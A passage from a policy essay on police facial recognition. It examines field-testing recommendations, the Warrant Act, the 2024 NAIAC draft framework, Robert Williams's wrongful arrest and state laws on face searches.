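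- The White House budget office should recommend a standard approach to field tests for federal law enforcement agencies, with a baseline, a stated method and public results. An agency could skip the test if another had already tested the tool under the same policy and in similar conditions.
- Agencies should have to publish their plans and results, even if they decide not to adopt the tool.
- The government should pay for field tests by state and local police and support the research.

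The paper includes a checklist for planning a test. A department describes the tool and the limits on its use, and then states what officers would do without it. That baseline is the "existing methods" side of the comparison Ray wanted in 2020. The department next picks the strongest research method it can manage. From weakest to strongest, the options are:

1. Compare a case with a similar one in which police did not use the tool.
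2. Compare results before and after the tool arrives.
3. Make the same comparison, but also track a place that didn't adopt the tool.
4. Introduce the tool in different precincts at different times.
5. Assign cases or officers to the tool at random.
6. Do the same, but hide from officers whether a lead came from the tool.

A randomized trial of face searches could take cases with a usable probe image and search for a match in half of them, while detectives handle the rest by ordinary means. Researchers would then compare how many cases police solved and how many innocent people they arrested, overall and by race. They would also need a way to establish who was in the image other than by an arrest, since the match itself may have led to the arrest.

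The committee warns that small tests prove little, and this is especially true for wrongful arrests. If a pilot covers 300 cases and leads to no wrongful arrests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

In the Miami study that the paper gives as an example, cases that used the police department's real-time crime centre had 66% better odds of being solved than similar cases that didn't. If police would otherwise have solved 40 cases in 100, that means about 53. But the study evaluated a whole set of technologies, so it doesn't show what face searches alone would add. It does suggest that testing is practical. Bambauer, the subcommittee's chair, told FedScoop that the Miami police found the process "wasn't onerous".

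These recommendations are weaker than Ray's moratorium. The committee describes field testing as a step before full adoption, but it offers state and local police only money and support. City police departments like those that made the arrests in Detroit and New York could ignore the checklist and keep using facial recognition.

### Testing before schools buy

Ray returned to the subject in August 2026, writing with Boitey about schools. They want vendors to provide published error rates, third-party tests and evidence of reliability before a district adopts a surveillance product. Otherwise, they write, the district may end up "discovering the false-positive rate on a live student". They put the burden of proof on the seller, as Ray did in 2020, but they don't repeat the .05 standard or call for a moratorium.

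Their lead case, Taki Allen's, involved weapon detection, so it isn't evidence of how often face searches fail. It is also an imperfect example of missing test results, because the school also mishandled the alert. A published false alarm rate might have made the principal more cautious about calling the police. A field test that included the staff's response could have exposed the problem directly.

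After the incident, the school system surveyed the community on whether to keep the software. Ray and Boitey argue that it should have consulted people before installing the software. This matches the first of the five questions Ray posed in 2020, which was whether the community had been informed and had a chance to respond.

### Objections to waiting

The technology think tank ITIF opposed any such pause a year before Ray proposed his. Its *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* argues that bans and moratoriums would make police less effective. Without the software, officers have to look through booking photos by hand or ask the public for help, which ITIF calls slow, inaccurate and expensive. ITIF also says people are often more biased than computers at recognising faces of other races.

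This objection is serious because a pause can also harm people if it leaves a violent offender free. Ray's version would do less harm of this kind than a ban, since pilots could continue, but nobody can say how much without the comparison he asked for. London's Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, says in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the technology is removing "thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders" from the streets. That figure doesn't show how many of them officers would have caught without it.

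ITIF is closer to Ray on testing than on when police should be allowed to use facial recognition. It wants the government to set accuracy standards that cover race and gender, and to make police meet them when they buy the software with federal grants, but it would let police keep using the software in the meantime.

Pilots can also do harm, because the stops police make during a trial are real. London's police ran ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* criticises them for inadequate safeguards and oversight. Outside analysis can change what police do, however. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that Essex police suspended live facial recognition after academics found that it was significantly more likely to identify Black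 people than members of other ethnic groups. But the force was already using the cameras on the public by then, and Ray wanted this kind of analysis done first.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks Ray's conditions don't address the main problem. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the EFF's view that the technology is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not" and calls for a ban. No accuracy test can resolve this objection, because software that never makes a mistake would be ideal for tracking protesters. Ray shares the worry about protesters, but his moratorium could end while that danger remained. A field test could measure some of the harm, and the committee's checklist includes effects on free speech and protest, but statistics can't determine how much of that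 harm is acceptable.

Guariglia also makes a practical argument that fits Ray's proposal better. Citing the Washington Post, he writes that officers routinely arrest the software's most likely match without investigating first, although police describe matches as mere leads. Unlike a laboratory test of the software, the comparison of policing outcomes that Ray wanted could detect this practice if the researchers counted wrongful arrests and checked what detectives had done before each one.

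## Limits on use and accountability when a match is wrong

Even well-tested software will sometimes match a suspect's picture to the wrong person. Ray therefore also wanted rules on who hears about the technology before police adopt it, what police may do with the data, and who is liable when they break the rules. His proposals were brief. The subcommittee he later joined wrote much more detailed ones, but its members disagreed on several of those that matter most for preventing wrongful arrests.

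### Ray's proposals on notice, privacy and penalties

In his Brookings report, Ray argued that police should announce a new technology through local media, mail, email or social media before they start using it. Residents should be able to ask questions and make suggestions, and a town hall or a church visit would not be enough. One of his examples was San Diego, which presented its "smart" street lights as a way to save energy. Police then used the sensors to record video and solve crimes, and many residents objected that nobody had asked them. The example suggests that police should notify the public again whenever they find a new use for a technology they already have.

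Ray's model was New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which the city council passed in June 2020. It requires the police to publish a draft policy for each surveillance tool, take public comments for 45 days and then publish a final version. They must consider the comments but don't need anyone's approval. The published policies give residents and journalists a standard to check the police against, but they don't prevent careless arrests. The law had been in force for more than four years when New York police arrested Trevis Williams.

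On privacy, Ray started from body-worn cameras, where officers tell people that they are being recorded. "For facial recognition, we must move beyond consent," he wrote. He wanted limits on the personal details that software collects and links, and he thought people should know how long police keep their data and why. He also considered warning signs useful. He was right that consent is a poor safeguard, because the person in a probe image usually doesn't know about the search, and few people can do without a driving licence to stay out of a database. But he proposed no time limit for keeping data. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, doesn't require police to delete what they lawfully collect, and they generally don't, according to the Brookings Institution's *Setting guidelines for facial recognition and law enforcement*.

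Ray wrote only one sentence about penalties, saying that policymakers must consider them for agencies and companies that violate safeguards. He did not suggest a specific penalty, such as a fine or a right to sue.

### The Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act

Ray discussed only one facial recognition bill in detail, the Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act, which he called "a good step forward". Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced it in November 2019. It would have required federal agents to get a warrant, based on probable cause, to use facial recognition to track a particular person in public for more than 72 hours. Each warrant would have lasted at most 30 days.

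The bill also provided some accountability. Ray said the federal courts' administrative office would have reported to Congress each year on the number of court orders, the offences involved, how often agents used the technology, how many people they observed and how many they misidentified. According to Legilist's *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2019* (2019), a person agents had tracked unlawfully could have asked a court to exclude the resulting evidence. That remedy helps a defendant but does little for someone police wrongly arrest and release without charge.

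The senators explained their reasoning at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *How to Build Guardrails for Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Lee relied on two Supreme Court cases, one about 28 days of GPS tracking and the other about 127 days of phone location records. The court did not settle in either case how long tracking must last before it requires a warrant. To explain the 72-hour limit, Lee recalled a law professor who said that when a line is hard to draw, "you draw the line at seven", and joked that he and Coons had added a two. Coons called the limit "an opening position".

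Ray identified two loopholes in the bill. Police could keep each period of tracking under 72 hours, or claim that national security was at stake, which seemed to him to override the bill. Ten 71-hour periods with short breaks between them total 710 hours, longer than the 28 days in the GPS case. A judge might treat them as one continuous effort, but Congress could have removed the doubt by counting total hours over a month.

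Ray did not mention a bigger gap in the bill, which did not cover a single search of a still photograph. Reason's *Senators Introduce Bill To Limit Facial Recognition Technology* quotes wording under which agents needed no warrant to identify someone if they did not then track the person's movements, live or through old records. Ray's summary, that police would need a judge's approval to use facial recognition "for over 72 hours", obscures this. The searches behind the known wrongful arrests take minutes, and local police ran many of them, while the bill applied only to federal agencies. The annual count of misidentified people would also have missed these cases, because it drew on judges' reports about court orders.

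Lee knew that the bill did not cover most uses. He called it a place to start, and said that he and Coons had separately questioned the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security about searches of state driving licence photos. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2019* (2019) records no action after the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

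### The 2024 draft framework

In July 2024, NAIAC's law enforcement subcommittee issued a draft framework that covers the searches the Warrant Act left out. Its rules apply to "standard" use, such as identifying a suspect from an image of a crime scene. The members postponed rules on "surveillance", which they defined as using the technology on large groups, across many places, or to track a person over time.

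They proposed these rules without offering alternatives:

- **Vendors** must show high accuracy across demographic groups in NIST tests, disclose enough for independent experts to assess the product, and make it possible to audit who searched and why.
- **Police departments** must publish a use policy and have a designated employee reject requests that break it.
- **Search logs** must give the reason for each search, the case number, and the names of the employees who requested and ran it.
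- **Users** must have specialised training, and a trained person must review the results before anyone acts on them.
- **Probe images** must not be substantially altered or artificially generated unless NIST tests have validated the method. This would presumably rule out the New York police's use of Woody Harrelson's picture, which Ray had criticised.
- **Defendants** must receive full information about any face search in their case, including the results, even if the search did not lead police to them.

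Disclosure to the defence could matter a great deal at trial. A candidate list may show that several other people resembled the culprit as much as the defendant did, and his lawyer can ask whether detectives investigated any of them. But the right to disclosure begins only once there is a criminal case, and by then an innocent person may already have been arrested and jailed.

The members disagreed about who should authorise the technology. Some thought police should only have to inform local government and ask for feedback. Others wanted local government to approve it first, or wanted police to stop using it until the state legislature passed a law allowing it. Ray's 2020 proposal for public notice resembles the first and weakest of these, but no record shows which he supported on the subcommittee.

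They also disagreed about which crimes would justify a search. One proposal would allow searches for any offence police can make an arrest for, and the other only for "serious" offences. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the members' example of a definition of "serious" includes every felony as well as drunk driving.

Several members strongly objected to using databases of booking photos because the photos reflect past policing. A slight majority preferred private databases, which include people who have never had contact with the police. But some private databases hold photos taken from the internet without permission, and a larger database gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. Other options in the draft would ban private databases or require the companies to meet special security standards.

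The hardest disagreement was about how much weight a match should carry towards probable cause. One option would give it none. Another would treat it like an anonymous tip, which could count alongside other evidence but never be enough by itself. A third would count a match only if independent field tests had shown that the software performed consistently in similar conditions.

The members were still discussing lineups, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from several people or photographs. They suggested two possible rules. One would bar police from holding a lineup based on a face search unless they also had independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The other would allow the lineup but require such evidence before an arrest.

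The draft contains no penalties, which leaves unanswered Ray's question about what happens to those who break the rules. It calls for the heads of federal agencies to follow the principles and for the executive branch to use "all appropriate mechanisms" to bring in the more than 17,500 state and local police agencies.

### Published policies and yearly counts

The full committee did approve two related recommendations. NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) asked the White House budget office to make law enforcement agencies write a policy for each AI tool that affects safety or rights, and publish it if the tool belongs in the government's public inventory of AI uses. The policy would list the permitted purposes and offences, the authorised users, and the rules for keeping, sharing and deleting data. The members noted that police already rely on manuals, and that a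 lack of written policies can count against a department in court.

NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) called for yearly figures on how often agencies use each tool. For facial recognition, the figures would be broken down by type of crime, source of the image and role of the person searching. Agencies would also report the tool's total cost, including grants and private donations, which might reveal some of the free technology that worried Ray. He was absent when the subcommittee voted on this proposal.

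The idea came partly from a visit to Miami. According to FedScoop's *How often do law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI?*, subcommittee members asked the city's police how many times a year they used facial recognition and were told "around 40". Bambauer, the subcommittee's chair, said the figure changed her impression, because "It's not like everyone's being tracked everywhere." Anthony Bak of Palantir said such figures would also quickly show whether a department that says it uses a tool only for certain crimes actually does so.

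A count of searches helps measure how much surveillance there is, but not how much harm it does. Forty searches that each return 20 candidates show reviewers up to 800 faces, and the total would not reveal whether one of those people was carelessly arrested. The proposed reports would not have to include false matches, arrests or the race of the people police searched for. Without those figures, nobody could use the reports to test Ray's claim that the harm falls unequally. Adding the count of misidentified people that he had praised in the Warrant Act would help, though police often learn of a mistake only after an arrest.

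### Robert Williams's arrest as a test of the rules

In March 2019 a Michigan State Police examiner ran a still from a Detroit shop's security video through a face search, and the results included an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police put the photo in a six-picture lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and police used her choice to get a warrant for felony theft.

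| Rule | Would it have prevented the arrest? |
|---|---|
| Warrant Act | No. It covered only prolonged tracking by federal agents. |
| Notice to local government | No. Police could have gone ahead after hearing objections. |
| Authorisation by state law | Only if Michigan had not passed such a law. |
| Accuracy tests for vendors | Perhaps. Better software might have ranked Williams lower, but it can still return a lookalike. |
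| Searches only for serious crimes | No, if "serious" includes every felony. |
| Search logs | No. They would have helped investigators trace the mistake afterwards. |
| Review by a trained person | No. A state examiner had already reviewed the results. |
| No weight for the match | Probably not. Police could point to the contractor's choice as separate evidence. |
| No lineup without independent evidence | Yes. Police had only the face search. |
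| No arrest on a match and lineup alone | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Disclosure to the defence | No. It would have come after the arrest. |

Allowing face searches for fewer types of crime would also have prevented the search for Williams. Ray noted in his Brookings report that Detroit's 2019 rules restricted these searches to violent crimes and home invasions, which would have excluded a shop theft. But the city adopted those rules after it had searched for Williams.

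The ACLU, which represented Williams, objects that telling police to treat a match only as a lead does not prevent wrongful arrests. His case strongly supports this. The state police report that named him carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not establish probable cause. In a sense, detectives followed the warning by looking for more evidence, but the lineup they chose was a poor check on the software.

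A face search picks out people who look like the culprit. If police put one of them in a lineup with five people who look less like the culprit, a witness may well choose the lookalike. The match and the witness's choice then reflect the same resemblance, so treating them as two pieces of evidence counts that resemblance twice. This is a serious problem for the proposal to treat a match like an anonymous tip, because a tip and a lineup identification could together seem to amount to probable cause.

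Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance the software has found the right man, and that a witness picks the culprit from a lineup 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the chance that police have the right man to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%.

But if an innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that the witness would pick him half the time, the chance is only about 41%. The lineup has added little, although it looks like confirmation to a detective or a judge.

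The subcommittee's lineup rules are a good reply to the ACLU because they require evidence that does not depend on resemblance. Barring the lineup is safer than allowing it and discounting the result, because once a witness has picked someone, she may become more confident that he is the culprit, and detectives may accept weak evidence to complete the case.

Detroit had already accepted much of this in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a lineup that directly follows one. Mistakes are still possible, because requiring detectives to have other evidence against a suspect doesn't require them to look for evidence in his favour. Trevis Williams's height and phone location would have cleared him, but none of the subcommittee's proposals would have required New York police to check them.

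### What became of the framework, and the rules in late 2026

The full committee discussed the framework on 4 September 2024 but apparently never adopted it. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2024) for that meeting scheduled a vote on the field-testing paper but only a discussion of the framework. NAIAC's *Archived Information* (2025), which lists published work up to 21 January 2025, includes the papers on use policies and yearly reports but not the framework.

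A week later, the full committee voted for a draft report advising the new Trump administration on ten AI priorities, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The law enforcement subcommittee seems to have published nothing since. It may be dormant rather than abolished, since NIST still invites nominations. However, NIST's website no longer names the members and offers a list only on request.

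No federal statute sets general rules for police face searches. Federal agencies must follow memo M-25-21 from the White House budget office, dated 3 April 2025 (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). The memo requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI", which includes facial matching by law enforcement. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their effects, train their operators and provide human oversight. The memo does not cover city and state police.

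More than a dozen states limit police use of facial recognition, and their laws include several ideas that Ray and the subcommittee discussed. Washington State's law, in force since 2021, requires public notice and an accountability report before an agency adopts the technology, and it generally requires a warrant for ongoing surveillance. It also forbids police to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Montana requires a warrant even for a single search for a suspect in a serious crime.

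Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, limits searches to listed crimes and requires disclosure to the defence. A match can contribute to probable cause only if police support it with independently obtained evidence. That wording could matter in a case like Robert Williams's. Under Washington's rule, police could argue that the match was not their sole basis because they also had the contractor's choice. Under Maryland's, they would have to persuade a judge that a lineup built around the match was independent of it.
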